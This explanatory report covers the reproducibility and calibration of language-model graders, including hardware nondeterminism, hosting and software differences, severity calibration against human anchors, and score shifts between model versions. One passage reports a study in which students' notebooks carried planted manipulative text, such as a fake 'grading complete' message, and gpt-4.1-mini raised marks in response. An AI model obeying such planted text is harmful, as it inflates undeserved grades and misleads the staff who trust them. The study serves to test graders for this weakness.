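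In BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Each problem is worth 3.3 points on such a short test, which makes the variation look more dramatic than it is. On 500 other maths problems, the same model's average accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, even though over 90% of its answers changed somewhere in their wording. In FP32, that share fell to 2.2%. A steady average can still hide individual answers that switch between right and wrong.

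FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Mistral-7B's weights take up 14.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 29.2 gigabytes at 32 bits, more than any card in the Masaryk study can hold. To reduce memory use, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights at 16 bits and expands them to 32 just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of changed answers below 3.4%.

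More digits make a flip rarer but don't rule it out. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (September 2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues take the more direct approach of fixing the order in which numbers are added. Graphics cards of different generations normally multiply matrices in different ways, and their fastest parts round in ways that the manufacturer doesn't document. The paper's method, ReproFuse, avoids those parts and sets the order of every sum from the size of the matrices alone. It covers the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation.

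Cooper and colleagues tested these layers on three generations of NVIDIA cards, the A100, L40S and H100, and the outputs matched to the last bit. They then ran three complete models on four sets of questions. With ordinary BF16 software, the text differed between at least two of the cards for between 31% and 100% of the questions. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, no text differed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and only one question's text differed in the twelfth. For that question, two tokens were exactly tied on the H100 but not on the other cards, because ReproFuse does not cover attention. The final answer was still the same on all three cards.

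ReproFuse is also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. So far it has only been shown to work on NVIDIA's cards.

The same paper gives a formula for estimating how the risk grows with the length of a reply. If p is the chance that a change of card changes any one token, the chance that a reply of L tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. The measurements for ordinary BF16 software imply a p of very roughly 0.002 to 0.005. A 50-token reply would then change in about 9% to 24% of cases and a 500-token reply in about 61% to 93%. The formula tended to overestimate the changes that Cooper and colleagues observed, typically by about half, and most changes in wording would not affect the score. Still, rounding errors are more likely to change the text before the score if a grader writes a long explanation first than if it starts with the score.

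### The same weights at another host

When a university moves a rented open-weight model to another host, the model's name stays the same, but the service may differ. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 hosts for some DeepSeek models in late 2025. They found that listed prices were fairly similar, while speed, error handling and the longest text a host would accept varied more. A host with a low length limit may be unable to accept a long report. Li and colleagues did not test whether the hosts returned equivalent answers.

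One reason to doubt it is quantization, storing the weights at lower precision. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B shrinks from 14.6 gigabytes to about 3.7, but each weight can take only 16 values (usually rescaled for each small group of weights). Unlike a change in the order of addition, this changes the model itself, so the differences do not average out over repeated runs. *compar:IA* (2026), by the team behind the French government's site for comparing language models, reports that some hosts, notably ones reached through the service OpenRouter, may use quantized versions without disclosing it. Perš and colleagues ran Mistral 3 through OpenRouter, so a quantized copy could have contributed to its poor results on the handwritten exams, but there is no evidence that it did.

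Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran the best-controlled test of the software. They ran three small open-weight models on a single graphics card, at temperature 0 and with 16-bit weights, and changed only the program that ran them. The baseline was the standard library from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The table gives the average change from that baseline over 14 measures of accuracy and bias, in points out of 100.

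| Program | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face pipeline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LangChain | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| vLLM | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Ollama | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

LangChain used the same weights in memory as the baseline. Masoudian and colleagues trace LangChain's effect on Llama to the template, the fixed text and markers that software wraps around a prompt before the model receives it. They attribute vLLM's effect on Qwen to a different way of doing the calculations. Ollama converts the weights to another file format and also handles templates and tokens in its own way, and the test could not separate the effects of these differences.

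Individual verdicts again changed more than the averages did. In the worst combination of program and settings, 48% of Llama's verdicts on one test differed from the baseline, while the figure for Gemma never exceeded 13%. These models are much smaller than most models used for grading, and the tests were mainly multiple-choice questions, so the figures cannot be applied to essay marking. But Masoudian and colleagues cite *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) for similar effects in larger models.

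Default settings cause problems that are easier to avoid. When a user specified nothing, vLLM ran these models at temperature 1 and stopped after 16 tokens. The Hugging Face library stopped after 20 tokens, and Ollama set no limit. Under the vLLM and Hugging Face defaults, a grader that writes an explanation before the score would be cut off before reaching the score.

Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so the prompt changes every day. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different answers that would have matched if the date had not changed, which at first looked like a hardware problem. If a department uses this template to grade a paper in January and regrade it in March, the two prompts will differ even if nobody has edited them, unless the department also keeps the date fixed.

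Some developers now check hosts themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K2, published a test of tool calls. These are structured messages that another program must be able to read, much like a grader's JSON reply. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, with no formatting errors. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that when a contributor to vLLM ran the same test on downloaded weights, the first results were very different. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each.

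The programmer Simon Willison commented in August 2025 that even knowing a host's quantization may not be enough to predict how well a model will perform, and called for a standard set of conformance tests. A department that grades with a model can make a small test set by keeping a few dozen papers with their old scores and sending them to the new host before changing hosts. If the new scores differ from the old ones by more than two runs at the old host differ from each other, something in the serving stack has probably changed how the model grades.

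### Running the grader on one's own machine

An institution that runs the weights itself can hold nearly everything described above constant, including the batch size. The simplest way to fix the batch size is to grade one paper at a time. Thinking Machines found that results can also depend on how the software splits a long text and reuses earlier calculations, so switching off such shortcuts is safest. Grading the whole set twice and comparing the raw replies will then show whether anything still varies.

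This takes longer, since batching makes a graphics card efficient, but the model can still score 35 team reports overnight. Upkeep is the larger burden. Somebody has to preserve a working copy of old software, often without its later security fixes, and find a compatible card when the first one breaks. ReproFuse may ease the hardware problem for reviewers with a different NVIDIA card.

A department that uses a hosted model can reduce the effect of run-to-run variation by grading each paper several times and taking the median. Five runs with gpt-4.1 cost Hajizada and colleagues $12.07 for the whole class, compared with an estimated ten hours of grading by hand. The median can still change from one set of five runs to the next, but less than a single score would.

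Grading the same answer repeatedly can also show how close the model was to giving a different grade, provided the scores can vary. At temperature 0, a model that assigns a 51% probability to a 7 and 49% to another grade will give a 7 every time, so the student won't learn how close the result was. Hajizada and colleagues cite a method by Korthals and colleagues that compares repeated gradings and sends uncertain cases to a person. A department could use this method at a temperature above 0 and still make each run repeatable on its own machine by fixing the random seeds.

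Scoring the same answer repeatedly does not show whether the score is right. On the homework, gpt-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models, and no student's total changed by more than one point. On nine lab tests that teaching staff had already graded, its totals differed from the staff's by an average of 4.3 points out of 100 in the best case and 26.3 out of 130 in the worst. In the worst case, the correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.93, so the model ranked the students much as the staff did but seems to have marked on a different scale.

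Students can also cause errors that repeat. Hajizada and colleagues planted six kinds of manipulative text in weak test notebooks, such as a fake message announcing that grading was complete. gpt-4.1 never raised a score in response, but gpt-4.1-mini, also at temperature 0, raised the mark on one ten-point question for all six, by an average of one point. A department that regraded such a notebook with the same model would probably get the same inflated mark, and could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

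## Twelve models scoring the same essays

A department that wants to replace its grader will probably run the new model on essays that people have already marked and check how well the two sets of scores correlate. But a model's scores can correlate highly with people's and still be on a different scale, as the worst of the lab tests at Carnegie Mellon showed, so the model may fail students who should pass.

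In *LLM Judges as Raters* (published August 2026), independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 models score the same 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 are practice essays in Portuguese for the ENEM, Brazil's national exam at the end of secondary school. The ENEM rubric awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. The other 1,400 are in English and come from ASAP, a collection that the Hewlett Foundation released in 2012 for an automatic scoring competition.

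The models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team, and all ran on Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock. Each model scored every essay three times at temperature 0.7, except that only 11 took part in English because one became unavailable during the study. Because the models scored the same essays, differences in their averages reflect differences between the graders, not some graders getting weaker essays, as can happen when people divide the marking. The project took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

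### Equal correlations and unequal marks

The table shows the results for the Portuguese essays. A negative difference means the model is severe, scoring lower than the human reference on average. Kappa (quadratic weighted kappa) is a common measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance agreement.

| Model | Weights | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Kappa |
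|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | closed | −23 | .50 | .33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | −40 | .53 | .38 |
| Qwen3 32B | open | −55 | .49 | .24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | −56 | .51 | .36 |
| Nova Pro | closed | −63 | .51 | .31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | −101 | .51 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | −127 | .55 | .36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | −137 | .52 | .32 |
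| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | closed | −148 | .47 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | −189 | .53 | .25 |

The average differences span 219 points, while the correlations all lie between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, yet their average marks for the same essays are 149 points apart. The formula for the correlation explains how this can happen. With x for the model's scores, y for the human ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

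r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The calculation of r uses only each score's distance from the grader's average. If a grader takes 200 points off every essay, the average also falls by 200, so the distances and r stay the same. Kappa changes with severity, but also with other kinds of disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have a kappa of .36, although one is more than twice as severe as the other.

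Random noise does not explain differences in severity this large. When Sunkavalli repeated part of the scoring at temperature 0, no model's average moved by more than 9 points. The models also differed far more than trained people did. Two trained raters marked each ASAP essay, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but when compared more fairly, by standard deviation, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

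Programming courses have the same problem. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models mark 6,081 answers from an introductory course as 0, 0.5 or 1. Teachers had given an average of 0.73, and the models' averages ran from 0.29 to 0.61. Most models agreed closely with the majority verdict of all 18, but much less with the teachers. Agreement between a new model and the one it replaces is therefore weak evidence that either grades correctly.

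Some models hardly have this problem. Habibullah and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the first KAUST exam were essentially unbiased. The 12 models in the audit include none of the models that graded the KAUST exams best.

A model's severity changes with the task, so a department cannot look it up in a table like the one above. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient in Portuguese, but in English it scored below the human raters by an average of 19% of the range. Qwen3 32B was 1% below them on one set of English essays and 32% below on another. Rewording the rubric can also change which of two models is more severe. A paraphrase reversed the order of 3 of the 55 pairs of models in Portuguese and 12 in English.

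### At the pass mark

Sunkavalli calculated how a model's severity would affect pass/fail decisions at a pass mark of 600, using Nova Lite as the example. Of all the essays, 56% would have failed under the uncalibrated model but passed under the human reference, and 1% would have passed under the model but failed under the reference, so the model was wrong 57% of the time. Passing every essay would have been wrong at most 44% of the time, because the reference passed at least 56% of them.

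Adding a constant, estimated from 100 human-scored anchor essays, to Nova Lite's scores cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%. The total error fell by more than half, but about one essay in four was still wrongly passed or failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

Two trained human raters also scored one set of the English essays from 1 to 6, with a pass mark of 4. Essays that the second rater passed but the uncalibrated model failed made up between 11% and 86% of the set, depending on the model, with a median of 66%. Essays that the second rater passed but the first rater failed made up 4%.

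### Putting a new grader on the old scale

The simplest calibration assumes that the grader is equally severe with everyone. It adds a constant b to each raw score x, chosen so that the calibrated average equals the human one. This requires x̄ + b = ȳ, so b = ȳ − x̄ and

offset rule: calibrated score = x + (ȳ − x̄)

A grader may also use a narrower range of marks than people do. A linear rule, ax + b, can correct this too. Multiplying all the scores by a multiplies their standard deviation by a, so to match the human standard deviation s_y, a must be s_y/s_x. Matching the averages then gives b = ȳ − a·x̄, and together

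linear rule: calibrated score = ȳ + (s_y/s_x)(x − x̄)

Suppose the human scores on the anchor essays average 600, with a standard deviation of 120, while the new grader's scores average 480, with a standard deviation of 100. A raw score of 500 becomes 500 + 120 = 620 under the offset rule and 600 + 1.2 × 20 = 624 under the linear rule. The two rules give the same result for a raw score of 480, and their results differ more the further the raw score is from 480. With a pass mark of 500, a student with a raw score of 390 passes under the offset rule, with 510, but fails under the linear rule, with 492.

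Both rules come from traditional exams, where testing bodies use them to make up for one version of a test being harder than another. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, derives them for that purpose. There is also a third rule, the least-squares line, which predicts the human scores with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is r·s_y/s_x, so a weak correlation makes it flatter. With a correlation of .5, the invented example gives:

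| Raw score | Offset rule | Linear rule | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 500 | 480 | 540 |
| 480 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 500 | 620 | 624 | 612 |
| 580 | 700 | 720 | 660 |

When the grader is a poor guide, the least-squares line predicts a score close to the average for every student, because this keeps the squared error low. As a result, the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of only 60, half that of the human scores. If both follow a bell curve, about 20% of students fall below 500 on the human scale but only 5% on the calibrated one. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), a study from the American testing organisation ETS, describes the same conflict. Squared error is lowest when the spread is narrower than that of the human scores, but kappa is highest when the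 average and spread match the human ones.

Sunkavalli reports an average error of 191 points without calibration, 160 with the offset rule and 154 with "linear equating". The last figure is closer to what a least-squares line would give than to what the linear rule above would give. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 and the average correlation was about .515, so a least-squares line should have an error of 180·√(1 − r²), or 154, and a rule that restores the full human spread should have an error of 180·√(2(1 − r)), or 177. The audit also tried equipercentile calibration, which replaces a score at the model's 30th percentile with the score at the human 30th percentile, and its error was 178. Sunkavalli attributes this higher error to overfitting a small sample, but the second formula gives about the same error even with unlimited anchors. Most of the increase probably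 comes from restoring the human spread with a grader that correlates only moderately with people.

An institution therefore has to check the pass rate separately from the average error. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares model scores with labels from workers, calibration removed nearly all of the average bias, but the share of items accepted at a threshold was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance cut the error in the overall share to at most 0.1 points. A constant set without using the model's scores did about as well, so a correct overall pass rate is not evidence that the right people passed.

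### Why the ranking stays wrong

Suppose human markers give Ana 650 and Bruno 560, while the grader from the example gives Ana 470 and Bruno 500. The offset rule converts the grader's scores to 590 and 620, and the linear rule converts them to 588 and 624. With a pass mark of 600, Ana fails and Bruno passes under both rules, reversing the human decision. No choice of constants can prevent this, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number keeps Bruno ahead. Kolen makes the same point about a scholarship for the top 1% on a given test date, where converting the scores would not change who wins.

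The audit broke down the variation in scores by source. Differences in average severity between models had a standard deviation of 64 points. After allowing for severity, disagreements between models about particular essays had a standard deviation of 59 points, and differences between repeated calls to the same model had a standard deviation of 43. Calibration removes the differences in severity, and averaging many calls reduces the variation between calls, but neither removes the disagreements about particular essays.

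Some of these disagreements may arise because models and people give marks for different things. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' marks with the official marks on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. The models' marks followed linguistic features more closely than the human marks did. A student with sound ideas and plain prose could get too low a mark from such a grader, and changing the scale would not fix this.

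Corsi and colleagues also found that all three models scored the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, the models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the marker underrated, and almost any second score for those will be higher. Sunkavalli checked for this in the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the models with the other rater. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. Corsi and colleagues had only one moderated mark for each assignment, so the same artifact may inflate their result. Where the pattern is real, adjusting every score by the same amount will help weak writers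 at the expense of strong ones.

### How many anchors

With the offset rule, the average error on new essays was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The small gains follow from how the rule works. Let D be the standard deviation of the difference between human and model scores from essay to essay. An offset estimated from n anchors is itself off by about D/√n, so the typical error on a new essay is

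√(D² + D²/n) = D·√(1 + 1/n)

With D = 159, this gives exactly the three reported figures. Even unlimited anchors would leave an error of 159.

These averages are misleading for a school because they make 10 anchors look almost as good as 100. An error in the offset shifts every student's score in the same direction. That error is typically about 50 points with 10 anchors, about 29 with 30, and about 16 with 100. A 50-point shift is enough to change the pass rate of a whole year group.

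A more flexible correction is also possible, but it needs many more anchors. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, used ratings of chatbot replies to compare a straight-line correction with a neural network, which can learn a curve. With 100 anchors, the straight line reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well as the network. With 1,500, the network did better on every measure. Few courses have 1,500 marked essays, so most departments should stay with a constant or straight-line correction.

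The anchors have to come from the institution's own students. Corsi and colleagues tested three models at three universities, and GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa of the three at Cambridge but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. Each model used one prompt design at all three universities, with the local criteria filled in where the design called for them.

### New versions and a 20-essay check

The 12 models include five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same company. Judged by average Portuguese scores, the newer model was more lenient in two pairs and more severe in three. Both changes occurred within the Claude Sonnet line, where the average rose by 45 points from version 4 to 4.5 and fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. The average also fell by 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, and it rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite.

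To test whether chance could explain the shifts, Sunkavalli randomly flipped the signs of the essay-by-essay differences many times, each time recording the largest average shift among the five pairs. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of the random ones.

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally able year groups, its scores would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and it might blame the teaching. Calibrating each version on 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, though the remaining error for a single school had a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

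Detecting such a shift takes fewer essays and no new human marking. The school keeps some essays with their old scores, has the new version score them, and calculates the average change. If the changes have a standard deviation s, the average over m essays has a standard error of s/√m. For the five pairs, s was between 47 and 104 points, so with 20 essays the standard error is between 11 and 23 points. In simulations with the existing scores, a test on 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of runs. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Each simulated score was the average of three calls, so a school that makes only one call per essay would need somewhat more essays.

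Kappa changed along with severity in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had expected agreement with people to stay the same, so that a school watching only kappa would notice nothing. Watching kappa is still less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it doesn't show how far the school should move the scores. The 20-essay test produces an average, however, so it can miss individual changes that cancel out.

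### What averaging and adjusting did not do

Averaging several calls made the scores more stable, though one or two calls were enough for good consistency. Averaging did not make the scores as accurate as a trained person's. For each English set, Sunkavalli compared the error of the best model's three-call average with the typical difference between the two human raters. The model's error was smaller on one set (2.63 points against 2.74) and larger on the other three, including one where it was 3.54 points against 1.88.

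Averaging the scores from repeated calls to a model removes only the part of the error that changes from call to call. The audit's figures imply an average error on the Portuguese essays of about 194 points with one call, 191 with three and 189 with an unlimited number. Adjusting the scores by a constant estimated from 100 anchor essays reduces the error ten times as much as going from one call to three.

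Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using 180 reading reports from a graduate course in Hong Kong. Human graders had given 29 of the reports a B or lower. Single runs of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b placed 7 or 8 of these in the bottom fifth of the class, and the average of three runs placed 5 there. Random selection would place about 6 there. Combining different models does not reliably help either. In the British study, a weighted average of three models did no better than the best single model at any of the universities, because the models shared the same errors.

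The registered plan also included a prediction that correcting for severity would change which models look best. Sunkavalli estimated each model's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it on the other half, and ranked the models by kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of models changed places, but the largest reversal was .029, and chance could produce one of .107. The test could not have detected a reversal much smaller than .11, which is more than half the .20 range of kappas in the table, so modest changes in the ranking remain possible. For a department, the choice of model may matter less than the calibration. Removing each model's average bias narrowed the range of the models' errors on the Portuguese essays from 165–243 points to 153–180.

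The audit also tested for halo, the tendency of a good overall impression to raise every sub-score. The planned comparison suggested that models might show more halo than people do, but a later check on the same English essays suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open. Scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the effect, which matters if students receive the sub-scores as feedback.

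### How far the results reach

The human scores for the Portuguese essays are an imperfect reference because they come from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no information about who gave them. This doesn't affect the 219-point spread, since every model was compared with the same scores, but it makes any claim that a model is harsher than people less reliable. Errors in the human scores also lower the correlations. Casabianca and colleagues give the standard correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between two human raters. In English, that human correlation was between .62 and .77. If it were similar in Portuguese, an observed .52 would correspond to between .59 and .66 against an error-free human score. A grader with that correlation would still misjudge many students.

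All the models ran on one hosting platform, so a comparison between versions may involve a change in the serving stack as well as in the weights. Each language had one main prompt, and replies were limited to 100 tokens, which left no room for an explanation before the score.

Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. The evidence that the hypotheses came first is mainly the project's own records. The tests of calibration and of the 20-essay check came later, outside the registered plan. Their exact percentages are more doubtful than their general conclusions, which agree with ordinary statistics, as the formula for the number of anchors shows.

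Other studies are more favourable on accuracy. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models scored Estonia's national essay exams about as accurately and consistently as human raters. A review of 65 studies, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), concludes that agreement depends heavily on context.

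### Before the new grades count

Between connecting a new model and using its grades, an institution needs to do the following:

1. Fix the whole grader, including the prompt and settings, and start again if any of it changes.
2. Collect about 100 pieces of its own students' work, with enough of them near the pass mark, and have two people mark each one. A single marker is a shaky reference. Between the ten pairs of markers on the first KAUST exam, the average disagreement ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points out of 35.
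3. Run the new grader on these pieces, each in a fresh session. Zhou and colleagues found that keeping earlier reports in the conversation shifted the later grades.
4. Calculate the average difference, the correlation, and the numbers of wrongful passes and fails at the real pass mark. A common rule in the testing industry asks for a correlation or kappa of at least .70 and an average difference below 0.15 standard deviations. On the Portuguese essays, only Nova 2 Lite would meet the second condition, and none of the 12 models would meet the first.
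5. Fit the calibration on part of the anchor set and test it on the rest, then decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. If they aren't, the model should not decide grades.
6. Add the calibration formula to the records kept for each grade, and have the grader score a fixed set of essays again at regular intervals.

Having a person review the borderline cases, as many institutions would recommend, would save little work with these graders, because the remaining error makes nearly every essay borderline. With an error of 154 points, an essay with a calibrated score of 700 has about a 26% chance of falling below 600 on the human scale. The score would have to be about 853 to reduce that chance to 5%. Few essays would score that high, because the least-squares line gives scores with a standard deviation of only about 93.

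## Replacing a model with its next version

A new version of a grading model is a different grader, even when the rubric and prompt stay the same and the adapter needs little more than a new model name. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one such update shifted essay scores by 13% of the scale. A change in the average is fairly easy to find and correct, but an update can also change how students rank or leave the model unable to tell good work from bad.

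### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. That July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They asked the March and June versions of the model, which OpenAI offered to developers at the same time, whether certain numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

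AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite. Neither version could do the task, and only the guess had changed. The study's programming test had a similar flaw. It counted an answer as a failure if the model had put explanatory text around the code, and did not check whether the code was correct.

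Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers too. The revised version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so guessing is unlikely to explain the March version's 84%. The reply had left out composite numbers with factors below 30, which may have made its test harder. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

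The dispute was about whether GPT-4 had lost an ability or only changed its behaviour. AI as Normal Technology also noted that the effect is much the same for someone whose prompt has stopped working. An institution needs to know how its scores have changed and whether it can repair them. To find out, it needs two versions of the model that nobody can alter during the test.

### Three ways a score can change

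Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran this kind of test with open-weight models. They took an older and a newer version from each of three families, fixed every version by its hash, and had all six score the same research proposals. To sort the results, they describe a grader with a formula:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here x is a piece of work, v is the version of the model, and s_v(x) is the score. The list z(x) holds a rating for each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty, and the list w_v holds the importance of each criterion (not the model's weights). The dot means multiplying each rating by its importance and adding the results. The constant b_v makes the grader more lenient or more severe with everyone, and the function g_v converts the total into a score on the reporting scale. Before rounding, a higher total always gives a higher score.

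An update can change b, w or g. Suppose that proposal A rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, proposal B rates 5 and 8, and the old version gives soundness an importance of 0.6 and novelty 0.4:

| Version | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 |
| New b: adds 1 to every total | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| New w: swaps the two importances | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 |
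| New g: shrinks distances from 6 to a tenth, then rounds | 6.04, reported as 6 | 6.02, reported as 6 |

The new b adds 1 to every score, so subtracting 1 restores the old scores. The new w puts B ahead of A. A is 3 points better than B in soundness and 4 points worse in novelty, so A's score minus B's used to be 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = +0.2 and is now 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.2. The new g reduces resolution, the ability to tell pieces of work apart. It gives both A and B a 6, and nobody can recover the difference between them from those scores.

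Zhang and Yang prove when a conversion from old scores to new ones can work. If the new importances are all the same positive multiple c of the old ones, the conversion is

h(s) = g_new(c · (g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new)

This undoes the old conversion, removes the old constant, and applies the new version's settings. If the new importances are not a multiple of the old ones and the proposals are varied enough, some pairs of proposals will change order. No conversion that preserves the order of the old scores can then match the new version. Even a conversion that changes the order fails when two proposals have the same old score but different new ones.

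The formula is a simplification. It assumes that both versions rate each criterion identically, and nobody can observe z(x). Zhang and Yang had another model compare the two versions' written reasons whenever their scores differed by at least one point. In one model family, the assessment was the same and only the score differed in 46% of these cases, compared with 19% and 16% in the other two families. No person checked the comparison, but it suggests that versions often find different faults in the same text, so the formula is better for classifying an update's effects than for explaining them.

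### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral Small

Zhang and Yang used 348 proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, along with human reviewers' soundness scores and the flaws those reviewers had found. They used 48 of the proposals as anchors, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones. They registered their main tests in advance.

The table gives the main results. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Comparing two runs of the same version shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

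| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, in billions of parameters | 27 → 27 | 27 → 31 | 24 → 24 |
| Change in average score, outside the anchors | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors, in standard deviations | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| τ between the two versions | .61 | .51 | .18 |
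| τ between two runs of the old version / the new one | .70 / .68 | .70 / .82 | .34 / .76 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen's scale shifted between versions, but the new version separated clean from flawed proposals better than the old one. The shift was not easy to correct. A straight-line conversion fitted to 24 anchors overshot and left a slightly larger gap in the other direction. When fitted to 40 or more proposals drawn at random from the larger set, the conversion typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap. It did little to reduce the differences on individual proposals, but much of what remained was probably noise, because the differences between the two versions did not repeat reliably.

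The average score barely changed from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, but scores for low-rated and high-rated proposals changed a lot. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the highest third. A test of only the average change could easily pass this update. Gemma 4's ranking was probably also better than Gemma 3's, since its scores had the highest correlation with the reviewers' soundness scores of the six models (.59, against .29 to .35 for the others). An institution might well want this update, but it could not rank students scored by Gemma 3 together with students scored by Gemma 4.

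Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although the Mistral update had looked the least risky. Mistral AI described 3.2 as a "minor update" that should match or slightly improve on 3.1 outside three listed areas, one of which was following precise instructions, according to the model card copied in Red Hat's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*. Anyone who checked only the average would conclude that the new version was somewhat generous and would subtract a constant from every score, but the scores would still be nearly identical.

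The replies showed no other sign of a fault. All 252 that Zhang and Yang checked contained a readable score, and the written reasons were specific to each proposal. When they asked only for a list of defects, 3.2 listed an average of 8.75 per flawed anchor and 8.0 per clean one, while 3.1 had listed more for the clean ones. The new version could still tell the two groups apart, but its scores no longer reflected the difference.

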